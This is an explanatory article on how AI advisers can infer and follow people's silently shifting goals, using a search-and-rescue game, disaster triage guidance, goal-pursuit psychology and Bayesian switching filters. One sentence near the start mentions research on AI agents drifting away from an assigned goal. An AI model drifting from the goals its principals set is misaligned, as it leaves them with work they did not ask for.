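# How AI Assistants Infer and Follow People's Changing Goals During Complex Tasks

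## The problem, with a search-and-rescue example

People increasingly use AI systems to help with long, uncertain tasks, such as searching a damaged building or deciding which patients to treat first. An *adviser* is an AI system that recommends or assists in such a task while the person keeps the decision. It may be a program that suggests the next room to search, a robot that fetches equipment, or a language model that helps draft a plan. People seldom state their goals explicitly, and they change them during the task, so an adviser has to estimate them to be useful. A rescuer who set out to find the worst injured may a few minutes later be treating whoever is closest, without having told anyone. An adviser that misses this change will keep giving advice that suits the rescuer's earlier goal.

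The word "goal" covers several things that can change separately. A person's *final goal* is the outcome they ultimately want from the task. Their *working goal* is what they are trying to achieve right now, often a step towards the final goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for AI agents in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using the example of a literature review that serves a finished research project. Their paper studies AI agents that drift away from an assigned goal, which is a different problem from a person changing course. A *priority* is the weight a person gives one objective against others, such as speed against safety. A *goal shift* is a change in the final goal, the working goal or the priorities during the task, and it is a *silent shift* if the person does not announce it.

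The adviser's *belief* is a probability distribution over the goals the person might have. For example, it might give an 80% chance that the rescuer wants to treat the critically injured first and a 20% chance that she will treat anyone she meets. An *outdated goal* is one that she has dropped or revised but that still shapes the adviser's output.

### A ten-minute rescue mission

A search-and-rescue mission in Minecraft, a video game whose world is made of blocks, illustrates these distinctions. Researchers built the mission for *ASIST* (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme aimed to build AI that could infer what its human partners want and know, anticipate their needs and offer suitable help. Huang (2023) describes the mission's rules.

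A single player has ten minutes to search a partly collapsed office building and earns points by treating its 34 victims. Ten are critical. They take 15 seconds each to treat and are worth 30 points, but any still untreated five minutes into the mission die. The other 24 are ordinary victims, who take 7.5 seconds each, are worth 10 points and can be treated until the end. The player's floor plan predates the collapse, so it doesn't show the rubble blocking some hallways or the holes in some walls. A detector at the door of a room beeps once if the victims inside are all ordinary and twice if at least one is critical.

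A perfect score would be 540 points. Huang's 57 players each ran three versions of the mission. Those who had learned both what the beeps meant and how the two kinds of victim differed in points and treatment time averaged 398 points. Those who had learned only how the victims differed averaged 366, and those who had learned neither averaged 342. All the players had the same final goal, to score as many points as possible, but they pursued it through different working goals, partly because they knew different things.

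Researchers have continued to use this design. Later missions in the programme teamed three players as an engineer, a medic and a transporter, and *TRIBE* (2026), a study of how teams communicate, still uses the recordings. In *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3*, Huang, Freeman and colleagues added AI agents that gave or withheld advice. Other groups have built games with similar time pressure. In *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams* (2025), the most valuable victims disappear after two minutes of a five-minute session. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026), players receive AI guidance while victims near a fire decline faster than others.

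### What a second is worth

Not counting travel time, rescuing a critical victim earns 30 points for 15 seconds of work, or 2 points a second. Rescuing an ordinary victim earns 10 points for 7.5 seconds, or 1.33 points a second. A rescuer standing between the two should start with the critical victim.

Usually she has to walk. Suppose the nearest ordinary victim is 10 seconds away. Reaching and treating that victim takes 17.5 seconds, a rate of 0.57 points a second. A critical victim *t* seconds away yields 30 points in 15 + *t* seconds, and this is the higher rate only if

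$$\frac{30}{15+t} > \frac{10}{17.5}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad t < 37.5 \text{ seconds.}$$

The threshold depends on the rescuer's priorities. The game's scoring makes a critical victim worth three ordinary ones. A rescuer who privately cares about the number of people treated, not points, gives both kinds the same weight, so she should choose the critical victim only if the walk is within 2.5 seconds. If she gives a critical victim twice the weight of an ordinary one, the limit is 20 seconds. The building and the victims are the same in all three cases, but an adviser that has the weight wrong will send her through the wrong door.

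This comparison is flawed because it treats the choice as if it came only once, ignoring that ordinary victims can wait while critical ones can't. Suppose that at minute 4 a rescuer is 10 seconds from an ordinary victim and 40 seconds from a critical one, in opposite directions. The immediate rates are 0.57 for the ordinary victim and 0.55 for the critical one, so by that measure she should treat the ordinary victim first. But she would then take 67.5 seconds to reach the critical victim (10 to get to the ordinary victim, 7.5 for treatment, 10 to return and 40 to go on), and the critical victim dies after 60. If she goes to the critical victim first, she finishes treatment after 55 seconds and can still treat the ordinary victim afterward.

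Spending 55 seconds on the trip leaves her 55 fewer seconds for ordinary victims at the end of the mission. Leaving aside the walk back, the trip is worthwhile if she would have treated fewer than three ordinary victims in that time. By then she will probably have treated the easy ones, so the trip looks better than the immediate rates suggest.

The same reasoning over the whole mission favours a simple plan: treat only critical victims until minute 5, then turn to the others. Guo, Jena and colleagues, in *Transfer Learning for Human Navigation and Triage Strategies Prediction*, call this the "strict" strategy. Treating all ten critical victims takes 150 of the first 300 seconds, and treating the other 24 takes 180 of the second 300. That leaves 270 seconds for walking and searching, or about 8 seconds per victim, but the players' scores suggest that they needed much more. Leaving an ordinary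 victim for later can also be risky. Some of Huang's players said they would save a critical victim next, then treated an ordinary one they came across. They explained afterwards that with hallways blocked they might have had trouble finding that victim again.

So a player can keep one final goal for ten minutes and still reasonably have at least two working goals, rescuing critical victims before minute 5 and ordinary victims after it. She may also briefly depart from the first working goal without giving it up.

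### A model of the rescuer

An adviser needs a description of the task that lets it compare what the rescuer did with what she could have done. The standard description is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states (how things stand), actions (what the person can do), probabilities for the state that follows each action, and rewards (how good each outcome is). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the person got there.

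*Using Features at Multiple Temporal and Spatial Resolutions to Predict Human Behavior* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2022) represents the building in the rescue mission as a grid of 51 by 91 cells. The rescuer can move one cell up, down, left or right, or treat a victim in her cell, and a full mission takes roughly a thousand actions. A state records where she is, where the walls and rubble are, and which victims are still waiting. It must also include the time, because the same yellow block is worth 30 points at minute 4 and nothing at minute 6.

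The rewards come from a *reward function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. Here the scoring rules supply that function. The *value* of an action is the total reward the person can expect if she takes it and acts sensibly afterwards. The immediate rate was a poor measure of value at minute 4 because it left out the chance to collect the ordinary victim after heading for the critical one.

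If people always took the action with the highest value, one choice that did not fit a goal would be enough to rule that goal out. They don't. Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Human Strategies in Simulated Search and Rescue Task*, ran a pilot with eight players in an earlier version of the building and saw them choose their next objective in a way that was only roughly optimal. To imitate this in simulated rescuers they used the Boltzmann distribution, which in this setting also goes by the name of *softmax choice*. A person with goal *g* in state *s* picks action *a* with probability

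$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

where *Q* is the value of the action under that goal and the sum runs over all the actions open to her. The number β sets how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose her working goal is "critical first", and that under this goal a critical victim has a value of 30 and an ordinary one a value of 10. With β at 0.1 she goes for the critical victim 88% of the time. With β at 0 she may as well toss a coin, and at 0.3 she errs about once in 400 choices.

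In the middle setting, she treats an ordinary victim about one time in eight without any change of goal. Now suppose she has a different working goal, "nearest first", and the values are reversed because the ordinary victim is closer. She then treats the ordinary victim 88% of the time. The same action is about seven times as likely under this goal as under the other, and an adviser can learn about her goal from her actions only because of this difference.

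Softmax choice is more a convenience than a theory of human error. The player who stopped for an ordinary victim because the way back was long had a good reason, but the formula treats the stop as a mistake unless the values already account for the long trip back.

### The loop, and where a goal shift breaks it

An adviser repeatedly observes what the person does, infers which goals would make those actions likely, and gives advice based on that inference. In the rescue mission, the software that Guo and colleagues describe receives the rescuer's position and the contents of her field of view ten times a second. It also registers every door she opens and every treatment she starts or abandons.

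Some advice depends more than other advice on correctly inferring a rescuer's goals. *Learning Mental Models of Experts in a Simulated Search and Rescue Scenario* (Jena, 2021) proposes warnings about recently collapsed areas, which help a rescuer whatever she is trying to do. Guo and colleagues add hints about whether she is likely to find victims she would consider urgent. These hints are only as good as the estimate of what she considers urgent, and Guo and colleagues caution that advice based on a wrong prediction of a rescuer's intent may mislead her.

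Suppose an adviser treats the working goal as fixed for the whole mission. It starts by considering "critical first" and "nearest first" equally likely. During the first five minutes, the rescuer passes a dozen ordinary victims without stopping, and the adviser correctly becomes almost certain of "critical first". At minute 5, the remaining critical victims die and she turns to the ordinary ones.

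In minute 6 the adviser, still following "critical first", directs her to a room 30 seconds away where the detector beeped twice earlier. She can't save anyone there. The walk there and back takes a minute, in which she could have treated three ordinary victims, each 10 seconds from the last, for 30 points.

Her new behaviour does not correct the adviser's belief quickly either. Under the softmax numbers above, each ordinary victim she treats cancels the evidence of one she skipped, so she has to treat a dozen before the adviser is back to even odds. At 17.5 seconds each, that takes three and a half minutes, which brings the mission to minute 8:30.

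A programmer could fix this particular case with one line of code, because the rules set when the working goal has to change. Zhang and colleagues scored their predictions of the next victim's type only over the first five minutes, because after that a player has only ordinary victims left to treat.

Goal changes are harder to detect when they aren't tied to the clock. One of Huang's players stated an intention to save a critical victim next, searched several empty rooms in a row, and then treated the first ordinary victim in view. The player may have given up on critical victims, made a single exception, or had one of the lapses that softmax choice allows for. The adviser should change its recommendations only if the player had given up, but at the moment of the rescue the action looks the same in all three cases. Jain and colleagues found that such preferences tend to change with the time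 and with how near the victims are, so an adviser shouldn't assume that the working goal is fixed, even well before the deadline.

The advice also affects what the adviser observes next. If the rescuer walks to the far room in minute 6 because the adviser sent her there, the adviser then sees her heading for a critical victim. Unless it accounts for its own advice, it will count this as further evidence for "critical first".

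## Why goals and priorities shift during a task

Outside a game like the rescue mission, people rarely change their working goal at a fixed time, but the shifts have causes, and an adviser that considers these causes can anticipate some shifts. A working goal may end or run into an obstacle, or something more urgent may interrupt it. A deadline, a shortage or news may change what is worth doing. Sometimes people find out what they want only by doing the work.

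### How working goals end and begin

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the psychologist Herbert Simon assumed that people can attend to only a few things at once, so they pursue their goals mostly one after another. The goals form a hierarchy. In his example, walking to the 1400 block of a street consists of walking one block, crossing an intersection and checking whether that is far enough. Walking one block consists of steps with the left foot and the right. When a lower goal ends, attention returns to the goal above it, which supplies the next one. On this account, changing the immediate goal is an ordinary part of carrying out a plan.

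Simon listed four ways a lower goal can end. The person may achieve it, or may settle for a result that is good enough, as when a chess player accepts a move that wins a pawn. They may use up the time they were willing to spend and take the best option found so far. Or they may give up after everything they tried has failed. A medic may leave a bleeding casualty for any of these reasons. The bleeding may have stopped, or slowed enough for the journey to hospital, but she may also have run out of time or methods. An adviser that treats her departure as a sign of success may therefore take a casualty who still needs help off its list.

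An obstacle adds a working goal. In *Mass Casualty Triage*, Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues (2008) proposed SALT (sort, assess, life-saving interventions, and treatment or transport), a procedure for sorting large numbers of casualties in the United States. In Mayo Clinic's flow chart, *SALT Mass Casualty Triage*, responders first assess people who lie still, then those who can wave, then those who can walk. A responder whose working goal is to sort casualties may find one with a blocked airway. Opening the airway briefly becomes her working goal before she returns to sorting.

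Hospitals do something similar on a larger scale. The Institute of Medicine's *Guidance for Establishing Crisis Standards of Care for Use in Disaster Situations* (2009) advises a hospital that is short of ventilators or staff to substitute, conserve, adapt and reuse its resources, and to seek supplies or transfer patients, before it rations care. Each of these measures is a new working goal that serves the same final goal.

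### Interruption by something more urgent

In the simplest version of Simon's scheme, a new goal waits in a queue until the current one ends. That is too slow if a ceiling is about to fall. Simon concluded that people also need an interrupt system that monitors for urgent needs while they are busy and can set the current goal aside when such a need arises.

Simon identified much of what we call emotion with this interruption system. A sudden, intense stimulus stops the current goals and replaces them with new ones, and bodily arousal and the feeling of fear come with the interruption. The trigger can be danger in the surroundings, a physical need such as thirst, or an association in memory that arouses anxiety. Simon's theory draws on earlier research into attention and the nervous system, and he ran no experiment of his own. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later built a fuller theory on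 the same idea, that emotions accompany interruptions and conflicts among a person's goals.

Simon noted that people may abandon an interrupted goal or resume it. A medic who leaves a patient with a broken arm to help someone who has stopped breathing will probably come back, so an AI adviser shouldn't discard the goal of treating the arm just because the medic has stopped acting on it. The length of the medic's absence is only weak evidence of whether she will return.

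Experience also affects how easily people are interrupted. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road, while a skilled one can do both. A cry for help might likewise pull a trainee away from a half-finished dressing but leave an experienced medic's current goal unchanged. Simon argued that if interruptions keep coming, they also interrupt the response to the first one, and behaviour becomes disorganised. So if someone starts five treatments and finishes none, the switches may not be changes of mind that should guide an assistant's advice.

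### Two goals and one deadline

Many shifts are more gradual. A person with two things to finish moves back and forth between them, and psychologists have worked out fairly precisely what determines which one they work on.

Schmidt and DeShon (2007), in *What to Do?*, asked participants to write class schedules for the students of two fictitious colleges. They could write only one schedule at a time, and new students kept joining both queues. Participants generally worked on the college with more students waiting, but turned to the one with fewer as the deadline approached. When there was an incentive for only one college, progress on that college largely determined how participants divided their time.

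Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt (2010), in *A Formal, Computational Theory of Multiple-Goal Pursuit*, built a model that reproduces this reversal. At each moment the person works on the goal with the higher expected utility *U*, which is the product of two quantities. *Valence*, *V*, is how much it seems to matter to work on the goal now, and it grows with the distance still to go. *Expectancy*, *E*, is how likely the person thinks they are to reach the goal in time. Ballard, Vancouver and Neal, in *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines*, give the current form as

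$$U = V \times E, \qquad E = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma (TA - TR)}}$$

where *TA* is the time available, *TR* is the time required, and γ sets how sharply expectancy responds to the difference. If the two times are equal, expectancy is 0.5.

Suppose one college has eight students waiting and the other has four, and new arrivals keep the queues at those lengths. Each schedule takes a minute, valence is the number of students waiting, and γ is 0.5.

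| Minutes left | Utility of the queue of eight | Utility of the queue of four | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 × 0.998 = 7.98 | 4 × 1.00 = 4.00 | Queue of eight |
| 5 | 8 × 0.18 = 1.46 | 4 × 0.62 = 2.49 | Queue of four |

With 20 minutes left, either queue looks manageable and the longer one matters more. By five minutes, there is probably too little time to finish the longer queue. The priority switches to the shorter queue when about 7.4 minutes remain, shortly after it becomes too late to complete eight schedules. The person's final goal and the importance of each college stay the same throughout, and only the time left changes, so an adviser with the same clock could have predicted the switch.

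### Different deadlines

The studies behind the model gave both goals the same deadline, so they did not test how people choose between goals with different deadlines. When deadlines differ, the model implies that people will neglect the goal due sooner, because having less time lowers their expectancy of reaching it. Everyday experience suggests that people instead favor the goal due sooner.

Ballard and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 178 participants, who managed two crops on a simulated farm. Each crop had to reach 180 cm by the end of its growing season, but participants could water only one crop a week. In the basic version, a watered crop grew by 6 cm on average, and an unwatered one stayed about the same. The researchers varied the length of one crop's season from 10 to 50 weeks, along with how far it had to grow or how fast it could grow.

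Participants generally favoured the crop with the nearer deadline, unless it had so far to grow in so little time that it was unlikely to make it. They did this even in the second experiment, where the researchers adjusted growth rates to keep the ratio of time required to time available constant. In the third experiment, with short deadlines, participants gave most attention to crops under moderate time pressure and less to those that had plenty of time or almost no chance of finishing.

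To account for this, Ballard and colleagues changed the model in two ways. Valence became time pressure, *TR*/*TA*, in place of distance. They also discounted utility according to how far off the deadline was:

$$U = \frac{V \times E}{1 + \Gamma \, TA}$$

Here Γ measures how steeply the person discounts the future. For example, a near crop might need 30 cm of water in 10 weeks and a far crop 90 cm in 30 weeks. At 6 cm a week, they require 5 and 15 weeks of watering, so time pressure is 0.5 for both. With γ at 0.5 and Γ at 0.1, the near crop has a utility of 0.23 and the far crop 0.12, so the person waters the near one. The older model, which is based on distance, would favor the far crop by a wide margin. If the near crop also needs 90 cm, its time pressure triples, but its expectancy falls to 0.08 and its utility to 0.06, so the person switches to the far crop.

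The revised model best described the behaviour of 123 of the 178 participants, against 15 for the original. All were undergraduates playing a farming game, so the exact values won't carry over to a medic. But a medic would probably show the same general pattern, putting more effort into an urgent goal until it starts to look unreachable, then quickly withdrawing that effort.

Deadlines can also change how people feel about effort. Pisauro, Pollicino and colleagues (2026), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline*, had participants choose on each turn between an easy squeeze of a hand grip for more coins and a hard squeeze for fewer coins but more progress. When there was a target, participants had eight turns to reach it and lost the coins if they missed it. Without a target, the same people avoided effort. With one, they chose the harder squeeze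 more often the more progress they still needed per remaining turn, and also after a squeeze had brought less progress than usual. An adviser that had learned someone dislikes effort when no deadline was near would misjudge the same person once they had fallen behind.

People may also simplify their decisions when they have little time to think. Alister, Ballard and Herbert (2021), in *Pursuing Multiple Goals under Time Pressure*, found that participants in this situation tended to fall back on a rule based mainly on which deadline came first. An adviser predicting what someone will do next in an emergency should therefore probably give deadlines more weight than if the person were considering the options carefully.

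### Triage when patients worsen and supplies run out

*Triage* is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care and how much it would help them. Goals shift during triage because the sorting has to be repeated. The Institute of Medicine distinguishes primary triage, at a patient's first contact with the medical system, from secondary triage, after initial care, and tertiary triage, after further treatment. A casualty who could safely wait at noon may be in danger by 12:30. A medic who leaves another patient to treat that casualty has changed what she is doing, but she is still following the same rule for deciding whom to treat first.

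First assessments are also often wrong. Lerner and colleagues describe a review of 132 patients from a 2002 train crash. Responders had sorted 64 correctly, rated 65 as more urgent than they turned out to be, and rated three as less urgent. When errors are this common, much of what looks like a change of plan at a disaster may just be people learning who is badly hurt.

Shortages can change the goal itself. California's *CA COVID 19 Crisis Care Guidelines* (2023) divides care into three levels. Conventional care follows the usual routines. In contingency care, staff use supplies or people differently but give patients equivalent care, for example by replacing one antibiotic with another of the same class. In crisis care, resources are so scarce that the focus shifts from the individual patient to the best care for the whole patient population. Lerner and colleagues describe the same shift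 in mass casualty triage, from the best outcome for each patient to the best outcome for the greatest number.

Responders using SALT sort casualties in serious condition by whether they are likely to survive given current resources. Those who are likely to survive are "immediate" and get treatment first. The others are "expectant", meaning that responders expect them to die and treat others before them. Two people with identical injuries can therefore fall into different categories if a second surgical team arrives between their assessments.

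In triage, a patient's priority can depend on how many surgical teams are available. In a simplified example, one patient will die without a four-hour operation that gives her a 40% chance of survival. Four others need an hour of surgery each, and their chance of survival is 90% if they are treated promptly but 50% after a four-hour wait. Two teams can treat everyone, and on average 4.0 of the five survive. A single team saves 2.4 on average if it starts with the worst injured patient, and 3.6 if it treats the other four first. Her triage category therefore changes from "immediate" to "expectant", meaning not expected to survive, when only one team is available.

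Whether the surgeon's priorities have changed depends on what they were. If she always wanted as many survivors as possible, both decisions follow from that aim and only the number of teams differs. If her first duty was to the patient in front of her, she has had to give up that priority. While there are enough teams, an adviser can't tell from her choices which priority she holds, because she would treat everyone either way.

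The National Academies call the move to crisis care "a forced choice", because refusing to adjust would probably lead to more deaths. It is much less clear when a hospital should make the move. The Institute of Medicine's committee looked for measurements that would show this, such as the number of free beds, but found no evidence that any particular one had predictive value. The same event may also call for crisis care at a small rural hospital and conventional care at a major trauma centre, so an adviser has no dependable threshold to watch.

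Hospitals can also reverse the move, and they aim to return to conventional care as soon as they can. A patient whom doctors expected to die may do better than they thought or benefit from new supplies. Until then, staff may face the hardest decision in the guidance, which is whether to take a life-sustaining machine from one patient and give it to another who is more likely to survive. An adviser that used only the first sorting would miss both the patients who could now be treated and those whose machines might now go to someone else.

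### Finding out what one wants

People often don't know, or only partly know, what they want. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) argue that goals are partly hidden even from the people who hold them, and that people discover or revise them by acting and reflecting. They cite a 2008 study by Bond and colleagues in which people often left out objectives they later recognised as important. This also happened in organisations' strategic decisions.

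Suppose a planner asks an adviser for the fastest way to evacuate a children's ward. The first draft empties the ward in 40 minutes by sending patients to six hospitals, but in several cases it separates siblings. The planner objects and asks for a plan that keeps families together, even if it takes an hour. She may have cared about families from the start without thinking to say so, or the draft may have made her care more. Either way, her first request didn't fully describe what she wanted, and the adviser could hardly have gotten a full description by asking her to be more precise, because she needed a draft to react to.

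This cause is harder to anticipate than a deadline because nothing has changed except that a draft now exists. A revision early in a planning task deserves more trust than its timing might suggest, because the person has just learned something about her own aims.

### Why people hold on too long

All these causes push people to change goals, but people also resist changing. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) measured this resistance in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*. Thirty participants filled virtual nets with octopus, crab or fish, and earned a reward only when a net was full. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched kinds lost everything already in it. The amount of each kind on offer drifted from turn to turn and sometimes jumped.

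Switching could still fill the net sooner. Suppose a net holds 100 units and has 60 crabs in it, but crabs now come in at 5 a turn and fish at 25. If the offers stay the same, finishing with crabs will take eight more turns, while starting again with fish will take four. The researchers compared participants with a near-optimal model that simulated future offers and selected the kind with the shortest expected time to fill the net. People stayed with their current goal longer than the model did, and this tendency grew as the net filled up.

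Attention seems to be part of the explanation. In a separate task, participants saw the three symbols flash up and then marked where each had been. They were faster and more accurate for the symbol of the goal they were pursuing, although this did not affect their rewards. Those who favoured that symbol more also tended to stick with their goals more, with a correlation of 0.50. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 30 people (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.73).

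The researchers also distinguished between leaving a goal because it collapsed and leaving because a better one appeared. Both reasons had less influence as the net filled, but the influence of a better option faded faster. An adviser should therefore expect someone close to finishing to overlook a good alternative, but to respond somewhat more if the current goal collapses. *Building momentum* gives a compatible account in which steady progress sustains effort and a slump leads people to switch to something more attainable. *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit* (Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg, 2007) found in a diary study and two experiments that emotions about past progress, together with closeness to the goal, shape whether people press on, ease off or switch.

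Holton and colleagues then gave the task to 23 patients with brain damage. Damage to part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, was associated with less clinging to a goal. The five patients with this damage filled their nets faster than the other patients and about as fast as healthy people of the same age. The group was small, but the result suggests that clinging slowed people down in this game. It may not be a disadvantage elsewhere, since the researchers point out that focusing on one goal saves the effort of constant re-evaluation.

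The fishing game results appear to conflict with the scheduling study, where people left the goal that was closer to completion and worked on the one further behind. This is probably because finished schedules stayed finished, while leaving a goal in the fishing game destroyed the progress made on it. Progress on a half-searched floor is also kept when someone leaves, but progress on a half-tightened tourniquet is lost, so an adviser can expect more switching between floors than between tourniquets. The adviser can also expect some people to continue with a task after the reasons for it have gone, so persistence is rather weak evidence that they still value the goal.

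### One action, four explanations

During a task, a person may revise their final goal, their working goal, their priorities, or only their beliefs about the world. Suppose a medic is walking towards casualty A, the most badly injured person in sight, but turns back and starts treating casualty B, whose injuries are less severe. A change in any of the four could explain why she turned back.

| What changed | Why she turned back | Advice that would help now |
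|---|---|---|
| Final goal | She no longer aims to save as many people as possible. She wants to get her own team out, and B belongs to it. | Where the rest of her team is |
| Working goal | She still aims to save as many people as possible. As planned, she has stopped treating the worst injured and is preparing patients who can travel, because an ambulance leaves in five minutes. | Who else could be ready in five minutes |
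| Priorities | She has the same goals, but she now gives her own safety more weight against speed. She knew from the start that the path to A runs under a cracked wall. | A safer route to A |
| Beliefs only | She is still treating the worst injured person she can save. She saw A stop moving and thinks A is dead. | Whether A is alive |

These changes can happen together, since news about the world often leads to a new working goal. Separating them is useful, though, because they differ in how much of the adviser's earlier knowledge remains valid. If only the medic's beliefs have changed, she wants the same things as before and everything the adviser inferred about her choices still applies, but most of it may not if she has a new final goal.

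A person may also change course because of a false belief. If she turns from A to B because she thinks A is dead, and the adviser has a sensor reading that shows A is alive, the adviser should tell her at once. An adviser that mistook her turn for a change of goal would help her bandage B instead.

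## Inferring a goal that may change from a person's actions

When a medic turns back from one casualty towards another, an AI assistant advising her sees only that movement. To infer her goal, it needs a model of how she would act under different goals. It also has to allow that her goal may have changed in the last minute.

### Planning in reverse

*Bayesian inverse planning* is a method for working out which goals probably produced a person's actions. It reverses ordinary planning, which finds actions that will achieve a given goal. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) sets out a version that many later methods build on.

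The observer first assumes a planner. In their version, the person knows the surroundings, prefers short routes to long ones, and picks actions by the softmax rule. The observer then runs this planner once for each candidate goal, which gives the probability of every action under that goal. When the person acts, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

$$b_t(g) \propto P(a_t \mid s_t, g)\; b_{t-1}(g)$$

The new belief in goal *g* is the old belief multiplied by how likely the latest action was under *g*. The sign ∝ means the observer then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

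Suppose a rescuer is in a long corridor, with a critical victim at the east end and several ordinary victims at the west end. If she wants to reach the critical victim, a step west adds two steps to her trip, one out and one back. With a penalty of 1 per step and β at 0.7, the softmax rule has her step east 80% of the time and west 20%. If she wants to reach the ordinary victims, these probabilities are reversed. Each step is therefore four times as likely under the goal it serves as under the other. An adviser that starts at even odds assigns an 80% probability to the critical victim being her goal after one step east, and 94% after two.

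Roboticists call this repeated update recursive Bayesian filtering, and Siddarth Jain and Brenna Argall are among those who have applied it to assistive robots.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses the term "critical decision points" for states in which the goals call for different actions. In other states, the adviser may learn nothing about the rescuer's goal for some time because the best routes to different goals can share a long first stretch, as *WoRD* (2026) points out. If the rescuer changes her goal on a shared stretch without saying so, no method can detect the change from her movements. This usually does little harm, since the same directions suit both goals until the routes divide.

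A more serious weakness is the assumption that the person knows their surroundings. This planner cannot represent a false belief, so if a medic turns back because she wrongly thinks a casualty is dead, it can only treat the turn as noise or a new goal. Baker and colleagues left beliefs out partly because planning under uncertainty is much harder to compute.

### Letting the goal change

The update above assumes that one goal explains the whole record. A *switching filter* drops that assumption by adding a step. Before it takes the new action into account, it moves some of the belief from each goal to the others, to allow for a change since the last action:

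$$b_t(g) \propto P(a_t \mid s_t, g) \sum_{g'} P(g \mid g')\; b_{t-1}(g')$$

Here *P(g | g′)* is the chance that someone who had goal *g′* a moment ago now has goal *g*. If that chance is zero whenever *g* differs from *g′*, the formula reduces to the previous one.

Suppose the rescuer takes ten steps east, then changes her mind and walks west. If the filter assumes her goal is fixed, each step east multiplies the odds in favour of east by four, so ten steps raise them to about a million to one. Ten steps west only bring the odds back to even, so the filter doesn't favour west until the eleventh.

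Now suppose the adviser allows a 5% chance that the goal changes at each step. After the same ten steps east, its belief in "east" is 98.3%. Before the first step west, the allowance for change lowers that to 0.95 × 0.983 + 0.05 × 0.017, or 93.5%. A step west has a probability of 0.2 under "east" and 0.8 under "west". Multiplying each goal's belief by its probability gives 0.187 for "east" and 0.052 for "west", which rescale to 78% and 22%. A second step west lowers the belief in "east" to 43%, making "west" the more likely goal.

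| Steps seen | Belief in "west", fixed goal | Belief in "west", 5% chance of change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 east | 0.0001% | 1.7% |
| then 1 west | 0.0004% | 22% |
| then 2 west | 0.0015% | 57% |
| then 3 west | 0.006% | 84% |
| then 10 west | 50% | 98% |
| then 11 west | 80% | 98% |

The difference comes almost entirely from a limit on how confident the adviser can become. If there are two possible goals and the person has a chance *h* of switching at each step, the odds in favor of either goal before a new action can never exceed (1 − *h*)/*h*, which is 19 to 1 when *h* is 5%. The adviser would be no surer after a thousand steps east than after ten, so it never has much confidence to reverse when the goal changes.

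The same allowance would have helped the rescue-mission adviser that was still following "critical first" in minute 6. If it had allowed for a 5% chance that the goal changed with each action, it would have favoured the new working goal after seeing two ordinary victims treated (about 35 seconds) instead of more than a dozen.

### The price of reacting quickly

People also sometimes act against a goal they still have. The rescuer in the corridor steps the wrong way one time in five, perhaps to look through a doorway. If the adviser expects the goal to change often, it will mistake some of these steps for a change of goal.

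The next table shows how often this happens if she wants to go east throughout. A false alarm is a moment when the filter starts to favour west.

| Assumed chance of change per step | Steps west needed to detect a real change | False alarms per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 (after 10 steps east) | practically none |
| 1% | 3 | about 1 |
| 5% | 2 | about 4 |
| 20% | 1 | about 16 |

At 20%, the filter only follows the latest step. Going from 0% to 1% gives the best trade-off, since it cuts the delay from eleven steps to three and adds about one false alarm per hundred steps.

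Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the two-option filter for perception, where the hidden source of a signal may change. They found that the trade-off is harshest when each piece of evidence is weak and eases as the evidence gets stronger. An adviser might therefore do better to look for more informative actions than to adjust the assumed chance that the goal has changed. For example, which door a rescuer opens is better evidence of her goal than which way she drifts down a hallway.

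People seem to make a similar adjustment. In one of the experiments, participants judged which of two triangles on a screen had produced a star, while the source switched at rates from 5% to 95% per trial. Nobody told them the rates, but the rates they assumed, as inferred from their choices, had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ones. Participants were judging the source of a star rather than a person's goal, so the result only indirectly supports using such a filter on goals.

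An adviser can vary the chance it assigns to a goal change. If deadlines, interruptions and collapsing ceilings cause shifts, and the adviser can predict these events, it can raise the chance for a few steps and then lower it again. It can also treat some changes as more likely than others. In the rescue mission, a switch from critical to ordinary victims is nearly certain at minute 5, and switching back would be pointless.

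### How people read a changing path

Baker and colleagues wanted to know which assumptions about goals people make when they watch someone else move. They compared three inverse planning models and a simple rule:

- The single-goal model assumes one destination that never changes, so it can explain a detour only as noise.
- The changing-goal model is a switching filter. A parameter γ sets the chance that the goal changes after each action.
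- The subgoal model assumes one final destination but allows a stop on the way.
- The rule looks only at the latest move and guesses whatever the agent moved towards. It is the changing-goal model with γ at its maximum of 1.

The participants watched a dot move through a simple maze on a grid and learned that it was an alien heading for a goal. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 of these clips. A wall stood in the alien's way, and in some mazes the wall had a gap. Each clip stopped partway, and the viewer rated how likely the alien was to be heading for goal A, B or C.

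Earlier moves mattered when the wall had a gap. If the alien walked round the wall even though the gap led more directly to B, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, although the alien's next moves past the wall fitted both equally well. They had apparently reasoned that an alien bound for B would have used the gap. The latest-move rule rated the two about equal. If the alien then turned clearly towards B, participants switched to B at once, but the single-goal model still favoured A because of the earlier moves. Only the changing-goal model matched participants closely at both moments.

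In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a whole path and then rated what the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point on it. Their answers varied with the point they were asked about, which the single-goal and subgoal models cannot reproduce because each gives one answer for the entire path.

In the third experiment, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien, from different starting points to one visible goal. They then predicted whether, from a new starting point, it would take a direct route or one through a possible stopping place. People expected a stop when the earlier detours had been large and had passed through the same spot each time.

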